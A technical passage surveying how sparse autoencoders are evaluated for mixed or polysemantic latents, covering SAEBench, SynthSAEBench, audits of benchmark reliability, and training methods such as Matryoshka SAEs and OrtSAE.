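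For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of the birds, matching to the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. For the everyday scenes, matching kept improving or levelled off, while the response to edits declined at the largest sizes in three of the four designs. Larger dictionaries may contain more latents for combinations, such as a species with its usual plumage. These latents could match the labels without responding to a change in one attribute.

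All these SAEs are small, and the results are for images. A similar test for language models would need pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. Adding an adjective to a phrase, as Bolik and colleagues did, comes close, but it also changes the grammar and the position of the noun.

### Automated interpretation

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight tests for SAEs, replaces the correlation score of the founding studies with a simpler one. A language model gets a description of a latent and 14 new texts, and predicts which texts activate the latent. Two of the texts activate it most strongly, two come from a sample that favours strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

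Suppose the description of the cookie latent is "recipes for cookies", but only three of the four activating texts are recipes and the fourth is about browser cookies. The model misses the fourth text, so the description scores 13/14, or 93%. A description that mentions both kinds of cookies can score 100%. Even a useless description that leads the model to reject every text scores 71% if no random text activates the latent.

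So this test lowers a latent's score for activating in unrelated contexts only if the description omits some of them and the omitted ones appear among the few activating texts. The test is also unlikely to reveal an exception, such as the latent that misses "short", because one of the ten random texts would have to contain "short" and no other word starting with S. Composition, as in the latent for questions in Spanish, does not lower the score.

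Karvonen and colleagues found that scores increased with dictionary size and tended to be higher at low L0. They also trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights. The latents of these SAEs scored only slightly lower than those for the trained model, so a high score does not show that a latent represents something the model has learned.

Automated descriptions can also be wrong about latents that work well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that identified Italian examples with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

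### Probing and switching off latents in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues ran their tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Most of the comparisons use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Procedure | Mixing that can lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| loss recovered | replace activations with reconstructions and measure next-token prediction | none directly |
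| automated interpretation | predict activations from a description | unrelated contexts |
| sparse probing | predict a label from one or a few latents | unrelated contexts, exceptions, composition |
| absorption | measure how much of a first letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter | exceptions, summed decoder directions |
| targeted probe perturbation | zero the latents for one class and test classifiers for all classes | summed decoder directions, composition |
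| spurious correlation removal | zero the latents for an unwanted signal and test a classifier that relied on it | summed decoder directions, composition |
| RAVEL | change one fact about a city or person and check the others | summed decoder directions, composition |
| unlearning | suppress latents for dangerous biology and test other knowledge | summed decoder directions, unrelated contexts |

For sparse probing, the team used 35 yes-or-no tasks on professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, they chose the latent whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. All SAEs did clearly better than single coordinates of the activations, which had an accuracy of 0.65. But the scores of different SAEs were close and noisy, so this test gives little evidence about which SAE is less mixed.

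Targeted probe perturbation tests whether classes have separate latents. Researchers trained a classifier for each of five professions, then set to zero the 20 latents that contributed most to one classifier. If this lowers the accuracy for dentists by 20 percentage points and the average accuracy for the other professions by 5, the score is the difference, 0.15. If the latents for dentists also encode medicine, removing them would probably affect other medical professions, but none of the other four professions tested is medical.

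Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. Researchers set the latents for gender to zero and test the classifier on all four combinations of profession and gender. Suppose its accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, and a classifier trained on profession alone reaches 95%. The score is then (80 − 65)/(95 − 65) = 0.5. A latent that combines "nurse" with "woman" lowers the score, because zeroing it removes part of both signals. A low score can also mean that the gender concept is spread over more latents than the researchers removed.

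RAVEL, originally a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests whether latents separate different facts about the same thing. For example, researchers copy latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still names French as its language. A trained method selects which latents to copy, and it can select many. RAVEL therefore penalises splitting less than the tests with 20 latents do, and mainly penalises mixing that no choice of latents can avoid.

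SAEs scored best on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that at low L0, several concepts have to share the few active latents. These results support the conclusion of *Sparse but Wrong* that many SAEs are too sparse, although that paper estimated an L0 of about 200 for the same layer. Scores on spurious correlation removal were not similarly better at high L0, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between all the tests.

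SAEs with a better trade-off between error and sparsity often did no better on the other tests. The results also depended on the language model. One design had a large advantage in removing spurious correlations, but this disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M, which may represent professions and gender too weakly for the test to work. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines how far such scores can be trusted.

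### Why a larger SAE can look purer and absorb more

Wider SAEs had less overlap between labels, higher separability and better automated interpretation scores. In SAEBench, however, absorption got worse with width, and so did scores on targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal for most designs. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents showed the same pattern, with some measures improving with width and others getting worse.

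Absorption can reduce the overlap. For example, a small SAE might have one latent for nouns, one for verbs and one for words starting with S, and the texts might contain the noun "ship" and the verb "send". The strongest latents for nouns are "noun" and "starts with S", and the strongest for verbs are "verb" and "starts with S". Only "starts with S" is on both lists, so the overlap is one latent out of three, or 33%.

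A larger SAE adds latents for "ship" and "send", which absorb "starts with S". The "starts with S" latent no longer fires on those two words, and the decoder direction of each new latent combines the S direction with the direction for its word. The latents listed for nouns are now "noun" and "ship", and those listed for verbs are "verb" and "send", so the overlap is zero. Measured by overlap, polysemanticity has disappeared, although the decoder directions are more mixed than before.

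Separability rises for the same reason, since Fereidouni and colleagues give the maximum score to any latent that fires for only one label. Specific latents are also easier to describe, which raises their automated interpretation scores.

Switching off a concept has different effects in the small and large SAEs. In the small SAE, zeroing the "starts with S" latent removes the first-letter information from both "ship" and "send". In the large one, zeroing that latent affects neither word, and zeroing the "ship" and "send" latents removes the rest of each word's meaning along with the letter. Removing a concept cleanly therefore becomes harder as more specific latents absorb it.

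The decline has two other possible explanations. One is that twenty latents are a smaller share of a larger SAE, but when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 500, spurious correlation removal still got worse with width for most designs. The other is that the larger SAEs may have been less well trained, because every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens. The first-letter experiments by Chanin and colleagues, which used SAEs from a different source, make it unlikely that short training is the whole explanation.

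### Detecting concepts with latents or with supervised probes

If latents corresponded to the model's concepts, a few of them might make a better classifier than the raw activations, especially when examples are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma-2-9B. For each task they trained classifiers on 16 or 128 latents and compared them with five methods that use the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

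One study used validation data to choose a classifier for each of 113 tasks, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. This avoided favouring SAEs by trying many and reporting only the best. SAE classifiers were chosen on 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. They also didn't help on average when examples were few or classes were very unequal. When some training labels were wrong, a classifier on 128 SAE latents did no better than logistic regression.

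An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had found a small advantage for latents. It used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted the earlier study's method, latents won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they also let the baseline combine information from all tokens, which suggests that much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing latents with a weak baseline.

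SAE classifiers also often generalised worse to new kinds of text. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. The latent never fired on the French phrase. It looks more like an overly narrow latent, perhaps one that combines "living room" with "English", than a mixture of unrelated concepts.

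Individual latents can still be useful. One latent for ungrammatical sentences conflicted with many labels in a standard dataset, and those labels were often wrong. On those examples, the latent was more accurate than both logistic regression and a classifier with 128 latents. However, logistic regression could also uncover the mislabelled sentences, so an SAE was not needed to find them.

Splitting and absorption may explain part of the gap between latents and raw activations. Classifiers did better with more latents, as we would expect if each concept is spread over several, but more inputs usually help a classifier. The gap also has possible explanations that do not involve mixing. An SAE discards some of the information in the activations, and no classifier trained on the latents can recover it. Logistic regression on raw activations also learns the direction that best fits each task,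 which may not be one of the model's own concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of those concepts might offer only a mild advantage.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, and their results suggest that mixing is not the main cause of the gap in detection. The newest design, Matryoshka, considerably reduced absorption in SAEBench. If absorption caused most of the gap, Matryoshka SAEs should have been much better at detection. Newer designs were only slightly better, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

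### Steering with latents

Steering adds decoder directions to the model's activations, so it depends on them more directly than detection does. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixed directions are one reason for such results.

A later result points to the choice of latents instead. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and describe latents for steering. On the same benchmark, the SAEs then nearly matched the reference result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Contrary to an earlier study, they also found that a low L0 may not be important for steering. This would make it easier to use denser SAEs, which may mix fewer concepts.

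Selecting different latents does not change the decoder, so poor selection or wrong labels must account for much of the original gap. Mixing could cause some of the wrong labels. If a researcher labels the cookie latent "baking" and uses it to steer a model, the model's recipes may start to mention passwords. But better selection could help this much only if the SAEs already contained many latents with directions pure enough for steering.

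## Testing the measures where the true concepts are known

In artificial data, the designer chooses the concepts, so researchers can check whether an SAE has recovered them and whether its benchmark scores reflect how well it did so. Many of the artificial experiments described so far had between 2 and 50 concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a much larger data source, *SynthSAEBench*, that researchers can use to compare SAE designs and test the benchmarks.

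### A data source with 16,384 concepts

*SynthSAEBench* represents 16,384 concepts as directions in a 768-dimensional space. On average, a concept's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the closest other direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion concepts would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The most common concepts are present in up to 40% of inputs and the rarest in 0.05%.

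Two thirds of the concepts belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each tree starts with one general concept, which has four children, and the branching continues for two more levels. Two children of the same parent never occur together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Weak random correlations also link concepts in different trees. Since every concept is a single direction, curved concepts cannot explain any failure on this data.

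The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the concepts have no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect SAEs for language models to have too few latents as well. Both hedging and absorption can therefore occur with these data.

### Scores for recovery

The benchmark compares each SAE with the true concepts in several ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs every latent with a different concept so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It is the average absolute cosine between the paired directions.
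- Uniqueness looks up the closest concept for each latent, allowing repeats, and divides the number of different concepts found by the number of latents.
- F1 treats each latent as a detector for its closest concept and averages the results over all latents.

MCC and uniqueness depend on the decoder directions, while F1 depends mainly on when the latents fire. An example with two perpendicular concepts and two latents shows that all three differ from the polysemanticity score P of Mencattini and colleagues.

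| Directions of the two latents | P | MCC | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 A + 0.6 B and 0.6 A + 0.8 B | 0.36 | 0.8 | 1 |

The SAE in the second row has only pure latents but misses B, and its MCC is lower than that of the SAE in the third row, whose latents are both mixtures. Mencattini and colleagues object to using MCC as a measure of mixing for the same reason. A low MCC can come from duplicate latents, but a high MCC limits mixing. If an SAE has no more latents than there are concepts, P is at most 1 − MCC².

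### Which designs recover the concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs of each design at each value. Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, recovered the concepts best despite poor reconstruction. Their MCC reached 0.78, so P can be at most 0.39, and their F1 peaked at about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored similarly on most measures. As with the first-letter latents in Gemma, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

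For comparison, the team trained logistic regression probes on the activations, using the correct labels for the 4,096 most common concepts. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974. Each probe works like the encoder of a latent with its own threshold, so an ordinary one-step encoder could detect these concepts almost perfectly. The shortfall in F1 must therefore come from what the encoder learns when trained without labels.

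The gap in F1 has since closed on this data. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), a blog post, describes how Anthropic's model Claude ran experiments on the benchmark with little human guidance. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 by changing how a Matryoshka SAE is trained and adding a correction step to its encoder. A reader of the post reported an F1 of 0.989 by instead switching off active latents that contribute little to the reconstruction.

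MCC rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84. To test how high it could go, a decoder with 4,096 latents was trained on the true concept strengths, so that every latent fired exactly as it should. The MCC was still only about 0.87, probably because of hedging on the missing concepts. A latent can therefore detect its concept perfectly while its decoder direction still mixes in other concepts.

The improvements may not carry over to language models. The correction step seemed to fail in those models at the setting that worked best on the artificial data, and at weaker settings its effect was hard to distinguish from noise. The author also suspects that Claude partly adapted the SAE to this one artificial data source.

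### Better reconstruction with worse latents

Matching-pursuit SAEs had the opposite profile to Matryoshka SAEs in *SynthSAEBench*, with the best reconstruction but low MCC and F1. They have no separate encoder and choose their latents one after another:

1. Project the activation onto every decoder direction and choose the latent with the largest projection.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution from the activation.
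3. Repeat with the remainder until k steps are complete.

Suppose "sea" has the direction (1, 0) and "ships" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A text with "sea" at strength 2 and "ships" at strength 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). The first step chooses "sea" at 2.6 and leaves (0, 0.8). The second chooses "ships" at 0.64 and leaves a remainder of length 0.48. The method has found both concepts, but their directions overlap, so the remainder isn't zero. A third step could choose a latent for "desert" only because that latent's direction happens to point along the remainder.

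To test whether SAEs exploit such overlaps, the team varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Concepts overlap more with fewer dimensions, and most designs then reconstructed the activations less well. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, but their MCC and F1 fell. A rough calculation suggests this is because a 25-step search can lower the error considerably in 256 dimensions without finding any concepts. The best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of an unrelated vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but only about 1% in 1,536.

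This complicates the case for better encoders. A search can correct a one-step encoder's errors, but training rewards it for any reduction in reconstruction error, including reductions from chance overlaps. The same problem appeared in Claude's experiments, where using more than a few correction steps improved the reconstruction but made the latents follow the true concepts less closely.

### A different artificial data source

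Matryoshka SAEs also had the highest MCC and F1 in most variants of *SynthSAEBench*, which differed in correlations, frequencies and depth of the hierarchy. They did much worse in an experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), where the data had 3,200 independent concepts in 100 dimensions and each input contained about 20 of the concepts. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and L0.

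When all concepts were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 concepts matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. When some concepts were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common concepts.

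*SynthSAEBench* did not include plain TopK SAEs, so the two studies do not contradict each other about which design is best. They show that a design's success depends on the data. Korznikov and colleagues' data lacked the hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to handle, and its concepts overlapped far more than those in *SynthSAEBench*. Nobody knows which study's data is more like a language model's. But in both studies, SAEs that reconstructed the data well often failed to recover the concepts.

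### How repeatable benchmark scores are

Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits six of the scores in SAEBench. One check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between runs was noise. The table shows results for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The last column is the smallest difference between two SAEs that would be statistically reliable if each were scored once, about 3.9 times the standard deviation.

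| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sparse probing, 113 tasks, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sparse probing, SAEBench's own tasks, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

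Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one class and checks the other classes. With ten latents removed, the standard deviation was 39% of the average score, so a second SAE would have to score almost twice as high for the difference to be meaningful. The 113-task probing variant, based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, was among the most repeatable measures, probably because it averages over so many datasets.

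A repeatable score may still fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and recorded 34 scores during training. Only seven scores distinguished the variants reliably. Four were basic statistics such as reconstruction error, and the other three were the combined RAVEL score and two versions of the 113-task probing score. The scores' rankings of the four variants were also almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four SAEs that differed more.

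### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Their scores for reconstruction, sparse probing and automated interpretation improved. Scores for targeted probe perturbation fell for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. Scores for spurious correlation removal, which removes the latents for an unwanted signal, fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs, even at the usual setting of ten latents.

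An accurate measure of purity can fall as an SAE trains. In *Sparse but Wrong*, training moved an SAE away from the correct concepts, so a perfect measure of purity would have fallen during that run. Chanin treats a decline as a clear sign of a bad metric, because a trained SAE should be better than an untrained one, but the declines in Chanin's SAEs could reflect growing absorption or hedging. Checking this requires a comparison with known concepts.

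### Agreement with the true concepts

For that comparison, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, covering five designs and seven L0 values, and wrote artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. The probing tasks, for example, test for the presence of one concept or a combination such as "A or B". He could not include automated interpretation or RAVEL because they need real text.

The table shows rank correlations across the 35 SAEs. A value of 1 means a score ranks the SAEs exactly as MCC or F1 does, and −1 means it reverses the order.

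| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse probing, single concepts | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| sparse probing, single concepts | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
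| spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing agreed best with MCC. Some of this agreement may come from L0, because a higher L0 gives a probe more information and tends to raise MCC slightly. The probing score also reaches its maximum too early to separate good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly all the SAEs had accuracy above 0.99 on single concepts, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

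Targeted probe perturbation with ten latents was unrelated to MCC and negatively related to F1. It agreed better with MCC when the tasks used concepts too rare to have their own latents. Chanin suspects that the measure responds to some mixing between represented and missing concepts.

With ten latents removed, an SAE built from the true concepts scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although the measure otherwise looks reasonable at that setting. This is probably because removing one latent from a perfect SAE is enough to remove an unwanted concept, and the other nine may carry information that the classifier needs. Removing 500 latents would make this worse, which fits the change of sign in the table. The agreement with MCC at ten latents also depended on the data. In three variants of the artificial source, with five SAEs each, the correlation was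 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10.

These results are a better reason to distrust both removal tests than the declines during training are. Chanin recommends avoiding them and reporting sparse probing, preferably with 113 tasks, along with reconstruction, automated interpretation and the combined RAVEL score. He did not audit the absorption score because it measures one specific fault.

### SAEs with random parts

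Another way to test a score is to damage an SAE on purpose. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder directions, so each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. The combined RAVEL score, which measures whether editing one fact leaves others intact, fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and the scores on both removal tests fell to about zero. The sparse probing and automated interpretation scores did not change, because they use only the latents' activations. Neither method can detect a mixed decoder direction unless the mixing also affects when the latent fires.

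Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values. With a random decoder, probing accuracy was 0.70, the same as for a fully trained SAE. This is less surprising after Chanin's shuffling experiment, since the encoder could still learn and probing ignores the decoder. With a random encoder, accuracy was 0.65, about what Karvonen and colleagues found for single coordinates of the activations. Training the encoder therefore improves the score, but not by much.

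In a third version, each decoder direction could change during training, but its cosine similarity to its random initial direction had to stay at or above 0.8. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on automated interpretation (0.88 versus 0.90) and equalled or beat them on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores do not guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful concepts.

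The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still contain a learned part of length 0.6. It can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any concept, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has one of about 0.02. The fully fixed decoder is a stricter test, and its RAVEL scores were lower, at 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74. The third version still shows that these scores hardly penalise directions that are mostly unrelated to any concept.

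### A test based on the trade-off theorem

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* takes a different approach that doesn't require knowing the true concepts. It proves that stricter limits on L0 and reconstruction error can never lower the minimum amount of mixing. Mencattini and colleagues argue that a valid measure of mixing should show the same pattern across trained SAEs, and test this in two ways.

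If one SAE is at least as good as another on both L0 and error, and better on at least one, the theorem is supposed to imply that the better SAE is more mixed. The violation rate is the share of such pairs in which a score indicates the opposite, so it should be 0 for a valid measure and about 0.5 for a random one. The rank correlation compares the score with the sum of each SAE's ranks on L0 and error. It is 1 if measured mixing falls whenever the sum rises.

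Mencattini and colleagues calculated the violation rate and rank correlation for published SAEBench results on TopK and ReLU SAEs trained on Gemma. For the TopK SAEs, automated interpretation did worst, with a violation rate of 0.89 and a rank correlation of −0.68. Sparse probing had the best violation rate, 0.35, but its rank correlation was only 0.19. For the ReLU SAEs, eight of the nine scores had violation rates above 0.7. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used score clearly tracks mixing.

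This conclusion does not follow from the theorem. The theorem concerns the least mixed SAE within given limits, while the test compares SAEs that training happened to produce. Suppose one SAE has pure latents and another, whose training was stopped early, has mixed latents, a higher L0 and a higher error. Even under the true polysemanticity score P, this pair would count as a violation. But the theorem still holds, because the pure SAE also satisfies the looser limits.

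The theorem's proof also works for any other score, including one unrelated to mixing, such as the number of latents whose descriptions begin with a vowel. A violation therefore shows only that at least one of the trained SAEs scores above the minimum possible within its limits, not that the score fails to measure mixing.

A variant of *SynthSAEBench* with a deeper hierarchy suggests that such pairs occur in practice. At the same L0, SAEs with an L1 penalty did poorly on reconstruction, MCC and F1, while BatchTopK SAEs were in the middle on all three. According to the test, the BatchTopK SAEs should be more mixed because their reconstruction is better, yet their MCC and F1 were also better. Mencattini and colleagues avoid this pair by comparing SAEs within one design, but those SAEs can still differ in width or training.

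Width probably determines which SAE is better in most of the comparisons. Between two SAEs of the same design and width, the one with the higher L0 usually has the lower error, so neither is better on both. When one SAE is better on both, it will often be the wider one. For automated interpretation, the violation rate then mostly reflects the fact that wider and sparser SAEs get better descriptions, which Karvonen and colleagues had already found.

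The prediction may be right in some cases, because mixing lowers the error at a given L0. Matching-pursuit SAEs, for example, reconstruct better than Matryoshka SAEs, but their latents are worse. This is only a tendency, though. Researchers could test it by calculating the violation rate of P on SAEs trained on known concepts. If P failed too, the test would be no use for judging other scores.

### Reconciling the audits

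Chanin recommends automated interpretation, while Mencattini and colleagues rank it last. Their results are compatible because Chanin checked how noisy the score is, how well it distinguishes between SAEs and how it changes during training, and none of these checks shows that it measures mixing. The table compares the evidence for five scores.

| Score | Noise (standard deviation as share of average) | Correlation with MCC | Responds to shuffled decoder | Violation rate (TopK) |
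|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | 0.49 to 0.87 | no | 0.35 |
| automated interpretation | 0.5% | not tested | no | 0.89 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.2% | not tested | yes | 0.73 |
| spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 4.4% | 0.65 | yes | 0.61 |
| targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 39% | −0.03 | yes | 0.53 |

Automated interpretation gives nearly the same result each time, but so would any fixed calculation on the latents' activations. Automated interpretation cannot detect the "short" latent's extra "starts with S" component, however often researchers repeat it.

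Sparse probing has the best support, but its agreement with MCC depends on the encoder and decoder improving together. In ordinary training, an SAE that learns better decoder directions also tends to fire more accurately. This link is weaker in the SAE that Claude developed, which has a nearly perfect F1 of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.84. A training method that improves only the encoder could therefore raise probing scores while the decoder directions stay mixed.

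RAVEL depends on the decoder and has little noise, but nobody has compared it with known concepts. Its trained selection of latents can also compensate for some mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* uses the average cosine between decoder directions, which measures the decoder without labels, but neither audit included it. Chanin's 35 SAEs would be a harder test of this cosine measure than the earlier data with 50 concepts, because most of their concepts have no latent and many imply one another.

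## Training methods meant to reduce mixing

The ordinary SAE loss can reward mixed latents, so most proposed remedies add a term to it, and a few change the SAE's structure. Each targets particular kinds of mixing, and several make the reconstruction less accurate.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs take their name from Russian nesting dolls. Their latents have a fixed order, and the SAE must reconstruct each activation several times, first with only the earliest latents and then with larger and larger groups. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the errors of all these reconstructions:

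L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. For Gemma-2-2B, m took five values between 2,048 and 65,536. The earliest latents are used in every reconstruction, so they tend to learn general, common concepts, while later latents can specialise.

The method is mainly meant to reduce absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains a general latent for "starts with S", and a specific latent for "short" is added in a later one. On the word "short", the smallest dictionary can reconstruct "starts with S" and miss only "short", for a squared error of 1. If the general latent doesn't activate, the error is 2. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now increases the error of every reconstruction from a dictionary that contains the general latent without the specific one.

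At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. It also showed less splitting, averaging one latent per first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. A meta-SAE, which Leask and colleagues had used to decompose latents, explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder directions and 55% in the BatchTopK ones. This suggests that the Matryoshka latents are less composite, although related concepts can also share parts of their directions.

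In a small language model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and a general one that still fired on the name.

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations slightly less accurately than the BatchTopK SAE. At an L0 of 40, it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues also report that it takes about 50% longer to train, though a later study measured only 15%. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger dictionaries more weight in the loss, the language model's predictions from the reconstructions became as good as with BatchTopK, but absorption got worse.

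Matryoshka SAEs did not show this advantage on models trained only on board games, where researchers know many of the relevant concepts, such as which piece is on which square. They recovered these concepts about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly less well at high L0. Perhaps these concepts form fewer parent-child pairs than concepts in language do, which would leave less absorption to prevent.

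### Balancing absorption against hedging

The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is a small SAE, so it is prone to hedging. When it reconstructs "short" without a latent for that word, it can reduce its error by tilting the "starts with S" latent towards "short". Chanin and colleagues therefore describe Matryoshka SAEs as reducing absorption but increasing hedging.

Since hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent latent's encoder and absorption adds a negative one, Chanin and colleagues try to make the two cancel by giving each level of the loss its own weight:

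L = Σₘ βₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary Matryoshka loss. If only the full dictionary has a weight above zero, it is the standard SAE loss.

One test used artificial data with a parent concept, present on 25% of inputs, and three child concepts that each accompanied it 15% of the time. The inner dictionary contained a single latent. With a weight of 0 on the inner dictionary, the parent latent showed absorption, and with a very large weight it showed hedging. At 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled and the SAE came close to recovering all four concepts.

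For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels with 128 to 32,768 latents and set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gave the smallest dictionary a weight of only 0.32, produced the best results for splitting, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption stayed low. But spurious correlation removal improved at higher multiples. Chanin and colleagues could not explain why it disagreed with targeted probe perturbation, which is meant to measure the same thing, but both are among the less trustworthy scores in SAEBench.

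A single weight per level cannot balance every pair of concepts. The amount of hedging depends on how often a child occurs with its parent, so a weight that works for "short" may be wrong for a much more common word. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but leave this to future work.

Nesting also does not ensure that different training runs, or SAEs with different L0, learn the same general latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses this weakness using attribution, a measure of how much each latent contributes to the model's output. More stable latents would make results easier to reproduce, but they would not necessarily be purer, because every run could learn the same mixture of concepts.

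### Penalties on overlapping directions

Absorption and composition both produce latents whose decoder directions overlap, so an early idea was to penalise the overlap. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the L1 penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of concepts. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) credits Till, who wrote the post, with the argument that an activation can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, so an SAE may miss the true concepts unless its directions are nearly perpendicular.

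Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, developed this idea into a practical method. They add a penalty to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE:

penalty = γ × average over i of (maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

For each latent, the penalty depends only on the other decoder direction most similar to its own. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents would be slow, so each training step randomly divides the latents into eight groups and compares them only within a group. Any two latents are in the same group in about one of every eight steps.

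In the calculation with "short", the merged latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent latent, so their overlap adds 0.5 for each of the two latents before averaging. With separate latents, the overlap adds nothing.

The table shows results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 70. The composition rate is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE explains.

| SAE | Variance explained | Average highest cosine | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
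|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% on layer 12. It lost less than one percentage point of explained variance and took 4 to 11% longer to train than BatchTopK.

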